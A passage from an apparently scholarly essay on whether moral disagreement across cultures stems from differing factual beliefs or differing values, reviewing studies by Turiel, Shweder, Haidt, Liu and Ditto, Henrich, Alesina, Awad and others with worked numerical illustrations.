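While philosophers argued about how much moral disagreement factual beliefs could explain, psychologists were asking people whether particular acts hurt anyone. Many borrowed an interview method from the American psychologist Elliot Turiel. An interviewer describes a girl who pushes a boy off a swing because she wants to use it, and a boy who wears ordinary clothes to a school that requires a uniform. North American children typically say that pushing the boy would be wrong in any country, even if adults allowed it, but that the clothes would be fine at a school with different rules. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) note that people in earlier studies gave a characteristic set of answers about moral offences, particularly those with a victim.

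Turiel concluded that morality everywhere concerns harm, rights and justice, and that people treat other rules as conventions or private matters. If he is right, a society that morally condemns something its neighbours consider harmless should turn out to believe that it hurts or wrongs somebody.

### The widow who eats fish

In 1987 Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller published a large study that seemed to refute Turiel. They interviewed Brahman and "Untouchable" families in Bhubaneswar, an orthodox Hindu temple town in the Indian state of Orissa, and Jewish and Christian families in Hyde Park, the neighbourhood around the University of Chicago (Shweder 2012, *Culture and moral development*). Both groups included adults and children aged five to thirteen.

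The researchers used 39 stories, chosen after fieldwork in Bhubaneswar. Some were about harm and injustice, and others about food, clothing and the roles of men and women. In one, an eldest son has his hair cut the day after his father's death. In another, a widow eats fish. *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) reports that all the Indian groups treated such practices as moral obligations for everyone, while the Americans thought some of them were only conventions. Shweder and his colleagues concluded that people in Bhubaneswar made little or no use of the idea of a convention.

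Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied in the same year that the two groups were judging different acts. People in Bhubaneswar believed that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, and that a widow who ate it would act on her desires and so offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans would presumably agree that it is wrong to insult one's husband, but they did not believe that a widow would do so by eating fish. The two groups differed in what Duncker called situational meaning.

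To illustrate this with the formula from the first section, suppose the fish gives the widow 1 unit of pleasure and there is an 80% chance that she will act on her desires, in which case the spirit loses 5 units. People who believe this and give both spouses full weight get 1 − 0.8 × 5 = −3, so they forbid the meal. People who don't believe in the spirit get +1.

But an American who shared those beliefs might still reach a different verdict. She could believe that fish arouses desire and that the dead man minds what his widow does, and still think he has no claim on her. Many people think a living man may be hurt by his former wife's remarriage without being wronged by it. The two sides would then still disagree about what a widow owes her husband. An interviewer could have learned something about this by asking people in Bhubaneswar whether a widower's diet could offend his dead wife.

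Nisan and Koriat (1989) describe a similar difficulty in Israel. City children shared rewards with a partner according to how much each had produced, while children from a kibbutz, where equality is a central norm, tended to share equally. The children's comments suggested that they interpreted the situation differently rather than applying different principles. But a child who sees a task as a joint effort that calls for equal shares has already made part of the moral judgement.

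Shweder's later work suggests how he would answer Turiel. In 1990 he distinguished three moral codes, which cultures use to different degrees. The ethics of autonomy concerns harm, rights and justice. The ethics of community concerns duty, respect and the obligations of a person's role, and the ethics of divinity concerns purity and pollution. Under the ethics of community, a widow might do wrong by neglecting her duties as one, whether or not her husband's spirit notices. Belief in his spirit would then be part of a larger view of marriage, and someone who gave up that belief might still keep the rule.

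Turiel's group also criticised the method. Shweder and his colleagues had found few conventional judgements even among Americans, although Turiel had often found many, so Shweder's questions may have made such judgements hard to detect in either country.

### Who speaks for a moral code

In 1998 Shweder returned to the women of Bhubaneswar with Usha Menon. They found that many were discontented, felt unappreciated, and showed it by complaining, dragging their feet and withholding advice. Menon and Shweder thought the women still actively upheld a moral order that ranks chastity, duty and self-discipline above liberty and equality, and did not consider this behavior rebellion.

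Wainryb (2005), in *Moral Development in Culture*, objects that Menon and Shweder never explained what would count as genuine opposition. She had studied family conflicts among the Druze of northern Israel, where fathers and husbands have great authority. Men and women agreed that a wife or daughter should give way if the man objected to what she was doing. But most of the women and girls also called such demands unfair. They expected that a wife who refused might be divorced, thrown out of the house or physically harmed.

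People can give the same verdict for different reasons. "She should obey" may mean that a wife owes her husband obedience, or that she will be safer if she obeys. A woman who means only the second might give the opposite verdict if the law protected wives who refused. An interviewer who recorded only her verdict would count her as agreeing with her husband about what wives owe their husbands.

Menon and Shweder could still be right about Bhubaneswar despite the Druze findings, because people in one place may accept a rule that people elsewhere resent. Someone can also complain about the burdens of a duty that she believes she has. But the women in Wainryb's research called the demands unfair, and that judgment is better evidence about their values than their obedience or their complaints.

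### Dogs, flags and chickens

Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias designed their study to meet Turiel's objections. They wanted stories that people would find offensive but harmless, and they asked everyone whether the act in each story had hurt anybody. They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities, prosperous Porto Alegre in the south and poorer Recife in the north-east. In each city, they compared people of high and low social class, with 30 adults and 30 children in each group. The adults of high social class were university students.

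The researchers set all the stories in private, because a public act might upset onlookers. A woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces. A son breaks the promise he made to his dying mother to visit her grave every week. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A brother and sister kiss passionately on the mouth. The researchers told adults a fifth story, about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it.

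For each story, the interviewers asked whether the act was wrong and why, whether anyone was hurt, and whether seeing it would bother the listener. They also asked whether the person should be stopped or punished, and whether it would be all right for one country to have the custom and another not to. People who called the custom wrong wherever it was practised made a moral judgement in Turiel's sense.

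Differences in perceived harm were too small to explain the differences in verdicts. The following table gives the adults' average answers to the five stories:

| Group | Named some harm | Called the custom wrong everywhere | The same, counting only acts the person called harmless but offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, low class | 40% | 70% | 76% |
| Recife, high class | 41% | 26% | 33% |
| Porto Alegre, low class | 51% | 64% | 79% |
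| Porto Alegre, high class | 35% | 29% | 28% |
| Philadelphia, low class | 34% | 63% | 60% |
| Philadelphia, high class | 28% | 14% | 10% |

The last column is the most important because it leaves out every case in which the listener named a victim and still shows a large difference between classes in every city. Students in Philadelphia had more in common with students in Brazil than with their poorer neighbours. City mattered much less among adults. Before the researchers excluded any answers, it made no significant difference to whether adults called a custom wrong everywhere. Among children, both class and city had clear effects.

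Differences in how much the acts bothered people do not explain the result either. The Philadelphia students said 65% of the acts would bother them, a higher share than among poorer adults in either Brazilian city, but they said only 14% of the customs were wrong everywhere. Haidt and colleagues suggest that such people have learned not to condemn something just because it disgusts them. They may also have learned not to tell an interviewer that something is wrong unless they can name a victim, a rule that is as much about what one may say in an argument as about what is right.

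On the four stories that both groups heard in Recife, children of prosperous families called 82% of the customs wrong everywhere, compared with only 21% for university students. The children may have wanted to make a good impression, although the researchers tried to prevent this by first showing them that some customs can acceptably differ. Education or growing up may have narrowed what the students considered immoral, or may have taught them to defend their morality differently.

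### Whether disgust predicts better than harm

Haidt and his colleagues also argued that many people's verdicts followed their feelings more closely than their beliefs about harm. They classed four of their twelve groups as permissive and seven as moralising. In 70% of cases in the moralising groups, whether an act bothered someone matched whether he called it wrong everywhere. Whether he saw a victim matched that verdict in only 56% of cases. In the permissive groups, seeing a victim matched the verdict in 66% of cases, and being bothered matched it in 55%.

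These percentages exaggerate how much better one answer predicted verdicts than the other. The moralising groups called about 76% of the customs wrong everywhere, said they were bothered by roughly 67% of the acts, and saw harm in roughly 40%. Even if their verdicts were unrelated to either answer, feelings would match verdicts in 0.76 × 0.67 + 0.24 × 0.33, or about 59% of cases, and harm would match in 0.76 × 0.40 + 0.24 × 0.60, or about 45%. The real figures are each about 11 points higher, so neither answer predicted verdicts much better than the other. Feelings matched more often mainly because people who condemned most of the acts were also bothered by most of them. A similar calculation removes most of harm's advantage in the permissive groups.

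This does not affect the table above, because the table does not depend on matching. People who said that nobody was hurt disagreed widely about whether the act was wrong.

### What people mean by "nobody was hurt"

A person can believe that an act hurt nobody and still object to it because of its likely effects. Most people think a drunk driver who gets home safely did wrong, because he might have hurt someone. In the formula, a verdict depends on the outcomes people expected, but Haidt asked about harm the person in the story had actually done. The researchers counted possible victims when people mentioned them. For the kissing story, 59% of adults named harm to the siblings or to others, such as their parents. But someone who worried vaguely about where such behaviour leads might still have answered that nobody was hurt.

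The problem is worse in later experiments in which psychologists told people that an act was harmless. A well-known story describes a brother and sister who have sex once, use contraception and come to no harm. Edward Royzman and colleagues found that many participants did not believe that such an act would be harmless. Suppose 70 of 100 people condemn the siblings, and 40 of those 70 don't believe the act was harmless. Then at most 30 people condemn incest that they believe to be harmless, and the other 40 might change their minds if they believed what they were told.

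Haidt's team avoided this mistake by asking people what they believed. Their method also guards against people who invent a victim to justify a verdict they have already reached. One child condemned the woman who cut up the flag, then hesitantly suggested that it might clog the drain. If the drain was an afterthought, he would have condemned her anyway, so excluding his answer makes condemnation of harmless acts look rarer than it is.

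Factual beliefs about things other than harm also matter. A man may think God forbids eating dogs without thinking that it hurts anyone, and he might change his mind if he lost his faith. His disagreement with a Philadelphia student would then be derived, even though they agree that there was no victim. Religion probably does not explain much of the class difference in Brazil, though, because nearly everyone in both classes was Catholic. In each group of adults, only 7% to 16% of the reasons given referred to sin, disgust, human dignity or the natural order.

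Poorer adults more often mentioned duty and respect, or restated the rule, such as "it's wrong to eat your dog." People who only restate the rule have given no belief that anyone could correct. In the formula, their threshold *T* for eating a dog seems to be higher than the benefit of a dinner.

This is good evidence that different beliefs about who was hurt do not explain all moral disagreement. It is weaker evidence of fundamental disagreement, because people may have unexamined beliefs about what sort of people eat their pets, or about what would happen if everybody did. The researchers did not ask about such beliefs, so nobody knows whether correcting them would have changed any moral judgments.

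### Harm as people perceive it

Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray have revived the idea that all morality concerns harm, in a form meant to fit these findings. They hold that people judge an act immoral to the extent that they perceive someone intentionally causing damage to a vulnerable victim. This perception can be quick and intuitive. On their view, it doesn't matter that an outsider thinks eating a dead dog is harmless if the person who condemns it perceives damage to the family's children, or to their souls.

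Haidt and others developed a rival view called moral foundations theory. They think people have several separate sources of moral judgement, which include concerns about harm, loyalty, authority and purity, so people may condemn disloyalty or impurity without first perceiving a victim. Researchers have since used the theory in a survey of 25 populations.

Both sides accept that beliefs about harm influence moral verdicts and that verdicts also influence beliefs about harm. Haidt and his colleagues proposed this in 1993, and in Schein and Gray's account, people who have condemned an act tend to go on to perceive a victim. The two sides still disagree about whether a feeling such as disgust can produce a moral verdict directly, or only by making people perceive harm.

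The poorer adults in Haidt's study condemned acts after saying that nobody was hurt, which is a difficulty for Schein and Gray's theory. Schein and Gray could reply that people perceive some harm that they can't put into words. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test. If the only sign of perceived harm is that someone condemns the act, nobody could find a condemnation without perceived harm. As with Sidgwick's hypothesis, researchers would need to measure the cause independently of the verdict.

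Even if all moral judgement rests on perceived harm, it would not follow that most moral disagreement derives from disagreement about facts. People may perceive different victims because they have different information, but also because they care about different victims or because they had already condemned the act.

### Assumptions about vulnerability

In *Moral Disagreement via a Universal Harm-Based Mind*, a manuscript under review in September 2025, Womick, Kubin and colleagues, including Gray, argue that American liberals and conservatives share the same harm-based way of thinking about morality but make different assumptions about vulnerability. This would be a modern version of the reply about the widow, with political opponents in place of two distant peoples. Two voters who both want to protect the vulnerable might disagree about a law because they have different ideas about whom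 it would hurt.

How far this would support Sidgwick's or Boyd's explanation depends on what people mean when they call someone vulnerable. They may be predicting how badly a policy would hurt that person, or saying that the person deserves particular protection. Suppose a proposed police power prevents 3 units of harm to the public and inflicts 8 on innocent suspects. Ann knows this and gives everyone full weight, so she gets a net benefit of 3 − 8 = −5. Bob also gives suspects full weight but thinks they lose only 2, so he gets 3 − 2 = +1. Carl accepts that they lose 8 but gives them a weight of 0.25, so he also gets 3 − (0.25 × 8) = +1.

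Bob and Carl might both say that suspects are not especially vulnerable. Good evidence about wrongful arrests could persuade Bob to agree with Ann, but Carl already knows the figures and still disagrees with her. A researcher who asked only how vulnerable suspects are would classify the two men together, although Bob's disagreement with Ann is derived and Carl's is fundamental. The researcher could distinguish them by asking how many innocent people the police would arrest, what would happen to those people, and then how much harm to suspects would be acceptable to prevent a given harm to the public.

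A defender of moral foundations theory could accept that liberals and conservatives have different beliefs about vulnerability but deny that those beliefs cause their disagreements. Someone whose loyalty leads them to condemn flag burning may come to think of the country as vulnerable. Liberals and conservatives would then have different beliefs about vulnerability because they had different loyalties.

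### When beliefs follow verdicts

Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto published evidence in 2013 that people fit their factual beliefs to their moral views. They questioned more than 1,500 people about the death penalty, embryonic stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching high school students about condoms. They asked whether each policy was right or wrong regardless of its consequences, for example whether the death penalty is wrong even if it prevents violent crime. They also asked what effects people expected each policy to have.

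*Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, reports the same pattern for all four issues. The more immoral people considered a policy, the fewer benefits and the greater drawbacks they expected from it. Very few thought a policy was wrong but would work well. The researchers later found similar patterns for vegetarianism, casual sex, marijuana and global warming. People who considered same-sex marriage right were more likely to believe that legalising it would help the economy.

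Liu and Ditto found that people's beliefs about consequences matched their moral judgments even in an invented case, in which someone can stop a runaway trolley from killing several people by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. People who thought it wrong to push him were more likely to doubt that his body would stop the trolley, and they expected him to suffer more pain, although nobody had any special knowledge about how much he would suffer.

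These correlations could still mean that people condemn policies because they expect them to work badly, since people asked to set consequences aside may not do so. To test this, Liu and Ditto recorded people's views about the death penalty and then gave each person an essay arguing that it was either inherently moral or inherently immoral. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful executions or any other consequence. The essays changed people's moral views, and their factual beliefs changed in the same direction. Readers of the essay against the death penalty became more inclined to think that it failed to prevent crime and that innocent people would be executed.

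This is much better evidence than the survey, because the readers' earlier factual beliefs cannot explain why the two essays had different effects. It does not quite prove that the new moral views caused the new factual beliefs, since a reader impressed by an essay might revise his view of deterrence because he assumes that a persuasive writer is also right about the facts. But the simplest explanation is that people are uncomfortable believing that something wrong works well. Smith's Greek philosophers, who defended infanticide by its public utility, may have similarly fitted their beliefs about its consequences to their moral views.

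Moral disapproval also affects beliefs about what caused an accident. In a 1992 experiment by the psychologist Mark Alicke, participants read about a young man who had a traffic accident while hurrying home to hide something from his parents. They considered him more responsible for causing it if he was hiding cocaine than if he was hiding an anniversary present, though his reason for hurrying made no difference to what happened on the road. So when an interviewer uses people's beliefs about causes to explain their moral verdicts, the verdicts may have partly produced those beliefs.

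Liu and colleagues think people adjust both their moral verdicts and their factual beliefs until the two fit together, so someone may also change a moral view when the facts turn out differently. Their findings support Smyth's suspicion that people on both sides of the death penalty dispute cite deterrence for views they hold on other grounds. The findings do not show how many people would keep those views if the evidence on deterrence became overwhelming.

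### Why a correlation is not enough

Suppose that 80 of 100 northerners and 20 of 100 southerners oppose the death penalty. In both regions, every opponent believes that it doesn't deter murder, and every supporter believes that it does. A researcher who compares northerners and southerners with the same belief about deterrence will find no difference in their views on the death penalty, and might naturally conclude that beliefs about deterrence explain the regional difference.

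But the numbers would be the same if people had formed their moral views first and then adopted convenient factual beliefs, or if they had taken both from their political party. Collecting more answers to the same questions, or using more elaborate statistics, would not settle which of these happened. This matters to anyone who tries to infer values from people's stated reasons, including those who design machines to do so.

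We can tell these possibilities apart by seeing how people respond when new evidence challenges their belief. If northerners opposed the death penalty because they thought it didn't deter, convincing evidence that it does should make many of them reconsider their opposition. If they had adopted the belief to fit their verdict, they would be more likely to dispute the evidence or give another reason.

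### Changing the belief

In her first experiments on this question, reported in *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments*, Wainryb (1991) varied people's informational assumptions, the factual beliefs on which a moral verdict may rest, to see whether their verdicts changed. This is a more direct test than asking people for their reasons, since someone can give a reason that didn't influence their verdict. It is also better than comparing people who already have different beliefs, because those people probably differ in many other ways.

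In her 2005 chapter, Wainryb cites the experiment and her later work as evidence that children and adults base their moral judgements partly on what they believe the relevant facts are. This suggests that such beliefs are not always formed only after the judgement. But a belief can influence everyone's judgements without explaining why two groups disagree.

An invented example shows the difference. Most parents in one town approve of spanking a child who runs into the road, and they believe that it teaches the child to be careful. Most parents in another town disapprove, and they believe that it only frightens the child. Eighty per cent approve in the first town and 20% in the second, so the gap is 60 points. A researcher asks parents in both towns to suppose that spanking teaches, and then to suppose that it only frightens. Three possible results are:

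| Result | If spanking teaches: first town, second town | If it only frightens: first town, second town | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The belief explains nearly all of the disagreement | 80%, 75% | 25%, 20% | 5 points |
| The belief explains about half | 80%, 50% | 50%, 20% | 30 points |
| The belief explains hardly any | 80%, 25% | 75%, 20% | 55 points |

In the middle row, approval falls by 30 points in each town when parents suppose that spanking only frightens children. The researcher could correctly report that beliefs have a large effect on moral judgement. But the towns would still disagree by 30 points when parents in both suppose the same thing about spanking, and some of that disagreement might be fundamental. To find out how much of a disagreement is derived, researchers have to give both sides the same assumptions and measure the gap that remains.

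Participants in such an experiment may not accept what the researcher asks them to suppose, as Royzman's results suggest, so the researcher has to check. A parent asked to suppose that spanking only frightens may go on thinking that it teaches, and the gap will then look more fundamental than it is. People may also guess what the researcher expects and change an answer on paper that they would not change at home, which makes the gap look less fundamental than it is. Haidt and colleagues mention experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin in which people refused to sip juice that had held a cockroach, even after he told them that the insect was sterile. They might easily have said beforehand that they objected only to the germs.

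Researchers can reduce these problems by asking about acts that people have no settled opinion on. They could describe an invented animal, tell some participants that it feels pain and others that it does not, and ask both groups whether it is wrong to keep it in a small cage. Participants would have no earlier verdict to defend, so any difference between the groups would have to come from what they were told. If the researchers repeated this in two countries, they could see whether people given the same information still disagreed. But people's opinions about an invented animal may reveal little about the rules they learned as children.

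To find out why people hold an old rule, it helps to change one supposed fact at a time. No researcher could persuade a family in Hyde Park to believe in a dead husband's spirit, or a family in Bhubaneswar to stop believing in it. But an interviewer could ask people in Bhubaneswar to imagine a fish that has no effect on a woman's desires, and then ask whether a widow may eat it. If they said she may, Turiel, Killen and Helwig would have been right about why people objected to the meal. If they said she may not, the interviewer could ask whether eating it would still be wrong if her husband's spirit did not mind.

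## Comparisons of many societies, since 2001

Sidgwick chose examples that fitted his explanation. A better test is to measure the circumstances of many societies first, then check whether those circumstances predict what people approve of or do. Anthropologists and economists began doing this in the late 1990s with a bargaining game that economists had already tried on students in several countries.

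In the ultimatum game, two people who don't know each other's identity decide once how to split a sum of money, often worth a day's wages. The first offers part of it to the second. If the second accepts, both keep their shares, and if the second refuses, neither gets anything. Students usually offer between 40% and 50%. In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich tried the game with the Machiguenga, who grow crops in forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. Their average offer was 26% and their most common offer was 15%, yet only one of the 21 people who received offers refused.

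### Bargaining in small-scale societies

A dozen field workers then took the game to 15 societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001) reported the first results, and *Economic man in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich and colleagues, 2005) reported fuller ones, for 564 pairs of players. The Machiguenga made some of the lowest offers, and the whale hunters of Lamalera, in Indonesia, made the highest, 58% on average.

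Before analysing the offers, the researchers ranked the societies by how much people's living depended on cooperation outside the immediate family. Machiguenga families support themselves almost alone, whereas Lamalera families depend on large crews to catch whales. The researchers also ranked the societies by a combination of market involvement, settlement size and political complexity. Together, the two rankings accounted for 47% of the variance in average offers.

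The rankings were rough. The field workers stood in a line and changed places until each agreed that their society was in the right position. Henrich had already seen the results when he ranked the societies by complexity, although an outside expert who hadn't seen them produced nearly the same order. The researchers also said they could not tell which way the causation ran. People who already dealt fairly with outsiders may have found it easier to trade.

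Someone may offer half because he thinks it right, or because he expects the other player to refuse a smaller share. Henrich and his colleagues estimated which offer would have earned the first player the most, given what people in his society refused. Average offers were higher than this wherever they could estimate it. But the players did not know what others would refuse, and if they were as pessimistic as the data allowed, caution alone could explain the offers of several peoples. Among the Mapuche of Chile, the average offer was 33.5%, and the most profitable offer under the most pessimistic estimate was 33%. Two peoples with the same idea of fairness could therefore make different offers because they expected different refusals.

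Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, many players offered more than half, and responders often refused such offers. In these societies, accepting a gift puts the receiver in debt to the giver, who may later demand repayment in an unwelcome form. Duncker would have said that a generous offer meant something different to them. But the link between this custom and the refusals is the anthropologists' interpretation, and nobody could have collected the debt because the game was anonymous.

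*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) reports a second round of the project, which added the dictator game. In this simpler game, the first player divides the money without having to fear that the second will refuse. The team ran its games with 2,148 people in 15 populations, ten of them new to the project. It also replaced the market ranking with the share of a household's calories that came from purchased food. That share ranged from zero among the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, to 100% in Accra and Missouri.

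Average dictator offers ranged from 26% to 47%, and the share of calories that people purchased accounted for 52% of the variation between populations. Each 20-percentage-point increase in that share went with an offer about 3.4 percentage points higher, after the researchers allowed for age, sex, education, income, wealth, religion, household size and community size. Purchased calories and these other measures together accounted for only about 10% of the variation in individual offers.

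This supports Sidgwick on circumstances better than his own examples do, because researchers can count calories independently of anyone's views about fairness. It doesn't show that the differences are derived, because every player in the dictator game knows that whatever he keeps, the other player loses. If living among markets taught people over generations to care more about strangers, circumstances would explain why their values came to differ, but the values would still differ. A Hadza forager and an American might divide the money differently even if each knew everything about how the other lived.

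The players may also have made their own assumptions about their partners. The average Hadza camp in the study had only 43 people, so a player there might reasonably have thought that his anonymous partner was a friend he would share food with the next day anyway, and that keeping the money would do him little harm. The researchers hoped that cash and anonymity would make people treat the partner as a stranger, but they acknowledged that players might not have believed the game was anonymous.

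### Societies with common ancestors

In 1889 the English scientist Francis Galton raised a problem for all such comparisons. Societies may share customs because they descend from the same people or copy their neighbours, so they can't all be counted as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose 12 societies plough their fields and keep women at home, while 12 others farm with hoes and let women trade. If the first 12 all descend from one people who happened to have both the plough and the custom, and the other 12 from one people who had neither, they provide only two pieces of evidence that ploughs affect the position of women, not 24.

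Henrich and his colleagues dealt with this problem by adjusting for average differences between continents and for the likelihood that people within a population resemble one another. The link between markets and offers remained after both adjustments. Christians and Muslims had also seemed to make higher offers than other people, but that difference disappeared after the adjustment for continents, because people who followed neither religion were concentrated in a few places.

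Continent is only a rough measure of shared ancestry. Four of the 15 populations live in Kenya, and comparing them only with other Africans does not remove everything they have in common. Yet the first round of games showed that close neighbours can behave differently. The Achuar and Quichua of one community in Ecuador often intermarry, but the Achuar offered 43% on average and the Quichua 25%. In Mongolia, the Torguud and the Kazakhs played much alike despite their very different histories.

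### Ploughs and kinship

Ploughs may have affected the position of women. In 1970 the Danish economist Ester Boserup argued that ploughing takes upper-body strength, so men worked the fields and women worked at home in societies that ploughed. Women did more of the farming where people used hoes, she argued. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested whether this old division of labour still affects what people think. They found less equal gender norms among the descendants of peoples who ploughed, both in stated attitudes and in the share of women who took part in paid work, politics and business.

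People who already wanted women at home might have been quicker to adopt the plough. To rule this out, Alesina and colleagues used differences in soil and climate. The plough helps with some crops more than others, and where those crops grow well doesn't depend on people's views of women. Estimates based only on this variation were in the same direction. They do less to address Galton's problem, since neighbouring peoples share soil as well as ancestors. Good cereal land may also have affected women in other ways, for example by supporting states with large armies.

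The best evidence comes from the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. *On the Origins of Gender Roles* reports that those whose ancestors ploughed believe less in equality between men and women than others born and raised in the same country. Sidgwick would have called their attitudes a survival, since both groups live under the same laws and look for work in the same economy, and few of those with ploughing ancestors can ever have used a plough themselves.

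But it is unclear whether their parents passed on values or factual beliefs. They may have taught their children that a man's career matters more than a woman's, which is a value, or that small children suffer when their mothers go out to work, which is a factual belief. Either would make the children's survey answers less supportive of equality between men and women.

The economist Benjamin Enke reported a similar pattern for families in *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems* (2019). He used ethnographic records to score societies by how tightly extended families bound people together, for example whether married couples lived with their parents and whether people belonged to clans. Where kinship had been tight, people today put more weight on loyalty to their own group and less on rules that apply to everyone. They also relied more on shame and revenge, and less on guilt.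 Enke proposed that each set of attitudes helped people cooperate with those they dealt with. He also compared migrants living in the same country to separate the effects of ancestry from those of present surroundings.

If Enke is right, circumstances again explain the differences without making them derived. A man from a society of clans may understand that hiring his cousin is unfair to a better-qualified stranger and still think he owes his cousin the job. Enke's comparison of averages does not show whether the man would change his mind in a country with good courts and pensions, where his cousin could manage without him.

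### The fish that pregnant women avoid

A rule can also fit its effects closely when the people who follow it don't know what they are. Joseph Henrich and Natalie Henrich described an example from the Fijian island of Yasawa in *The evolution of cultural adaptations* (2010). The islanders eat a lot of fish. Some of the larger species, such as moray eels and barracuda, can carry ciguatera, a poison that builds up as bigger fish eat smaller ones. It is dangerous for adults and probably more so for a foetus or a nursing baby. Women on Yasawa avoid several of the most toxic species while pregnant or breastfeeding. The Henrichs estimated that these taboos reduce a woman's chance of fish poisoning by 30% during pregnancy and 60% during breastfeeding.

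The women largely agreed about what to avoid, but not about why. Many said they did not know and seemed to find the question odd. Others said it was the custom. Some thought that shark would give the baby rough skin, or that eel would give it smelly joints. They had learned the taboos mainly from older women in the family and from women the community respected for their knowledge.

The taboos fit Sidgwick's unconscious utilitarianism. They also show a limit of the formula from the first section, in which an act's real effects can influence a verdict only through what people believe about them. The formula may hold for each woman on Yasawa, but over generations the real effects could have shaped the rule even if no woman ever connected the eels with the poison. A family that avoided eels would have had fewer poisonings, and other women may have copied it because it was healthy and respected.

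A woman who avoids shark because it is the custom, and not to protect the baby's skin, has no belief about shark to correct. But she may trust that the older women have good reasons for the custom, and she might start eating shark if they told her it was safe. In that case, her verdict would rest on a factual belief about her elders.

The case is limited evidence about morality. Avoiding eel during pregnancy resembles following medical advice as much as obeying a moral rule, and the rate of poisoning does not show whether neighbours blame a woman who ignores the taboo. The Henrichs also found taboos on some foods that were not dangerous, which they attributed to people generalising from one food to another.

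### Holding the harm constant

Other researchers have tried to remove differences in beliefs about consequences by stating the consequences in the question. They argue that if everyone is told an act killed one person and saved five, any remaining disagreement must have another source.

The anthropologist Clark Barrett and colleagues took this approach in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (2016). They told stories to 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small-scale and the others in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine. In one story, a man takes someone else's bag, either on purpose or because he mistakes it for his own. Other stories concerned hitting someone, poisoning a water supply and eating a forbidden food. People everywhere paid some attention to intentions, but the amount varied greatly. Whether the man meant to take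 the bag mattered a great deal in Los Angeles but made little difference on Yasawa.

Since the owner loses the same bag in both versions, different estimates of the harm can hardly explain this. The result resembles the Maya study's, in which villagers judged harmful acts and omissions similarly. But people may also consider what will happen if accidents go unpunished. Where water is scarce and one careless person can poison everybody's supply, it may make sense to treat carelessness almost as severely as malice. Barrett and colleagues described only the harm that had already occurred, so participants had to make their own assumptions about the future.

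People on Yasawa also have a custom of not speculating about what others are thinking. The psychologist Rita McNamara and colleagues examined its effects in *Weighing outcome vs. intent across societies* (2019). Yasawans usually judged someone who caused harm by accident more harshly than someone who tried to and failed. When the researchers first prompted them to think about people's thoughts, they judged the failed attempt more harshly. The researchers hadn't given them new information about the case or an argument about the importance of intentions. Part of the difference that Barrett found may therefore come from what people habitually pay attention to, which is not quite a belief or a value.

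Five of Barrett's ten societies, including Yasawa and the Hadza, had also taken part in the 2010 bargaining games. Field research of this kind depends on anthropologists who have spent years with a people and speak the language, so the same few societies appear in study after study. Agreement between the studies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each had used different societies.

### Forty million choices about a crash

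*The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, used a website that showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked whom the car should kill. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made almost 40 million choices, but they were not selected to represent their countries, and many were young, educated men. On average, they preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to save a young person than an old one.

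Awad and colleagues sorted countries by their pattern of choices into three groups they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was weaker in the Eastern group, which included many Asian countries, than in the other two. These choices don't necessarily measure the weights *w* in the formula directly, because the size of the loss can differ even though every victim dies. Someone who saves a child over an old woman may value the child no more than the woman, and simply count the years of life each would lose. Someone who saves the woman may think that a family depends on her.

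Circumstances also seem to help explain why visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more willing to save pedestrians who were crossing illegally. In a city with few safe crossings and little enforcement, crossing against the signal may be the only practical way to reach the other side. A Finn and a Nigerian could then agree that people should bear the risks they choose to take, but disagree about whether the pedestrian had chosen that risk.

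### Trolleys in 45 countries

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) made a more controlled comparison in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*. They questioned 27,502 people in 45 countries, which they sorted into Awad's three groups. Each participant read one version of a story in which a man can save several people from a runaway trolley by causing one other person's death. In one version he diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills someone. In another he presses a switch that drops another man from a footbridge into the trolley's path, and in a third he pushes the other man off with a pole. Participants rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable).

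The following differences are for participants who passed all the researchers' checks:

| Group of countries | Fall in rating when he pushes the man instead of pressing a switch | Fall when the man's death is the means of stopping the trolley instead of a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Southern | 1.10 | 1.47 |
| Western | 0.59 | 1.46 |

In all three groups, people objected more when the man used his own strength and when he needed the victim's death to save the others. The regions differed by about half a point on the nine-point scale. The researchers had expected both effects to be stronger in collectivist countries, where people put the group before the individual, but found no strong evidence for this. In the Western group, the use of strength clearly mattered more when the death was intended, but the evidence from the Eastern group was inconclusive.

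The checks removed 81% of the participants from the main analysis. More than half of all participants already knew such dilemmas, and others found the material confusing or failed questions about what they had read. In the Eastern group, 19% found the material confusing, twice the share in the Western group. The researchers repeated the analysis with everyone included, and the two effects in the table remained in every region. However, most participants were young and educated, so the results may be similar across regions partly because students are similar across regions.

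These results count against a simple version of Sidgwick's explanation. People everywhere judged pushing someone differently from pressing a switch, even though the number of deaths is the same. The threshold *T* stands for an objection to the act itself, and most people seem to have a higher *T* for pushing. That would be a shared feature of human morality rather than a difference between codes, and it would have little to do with happiness.

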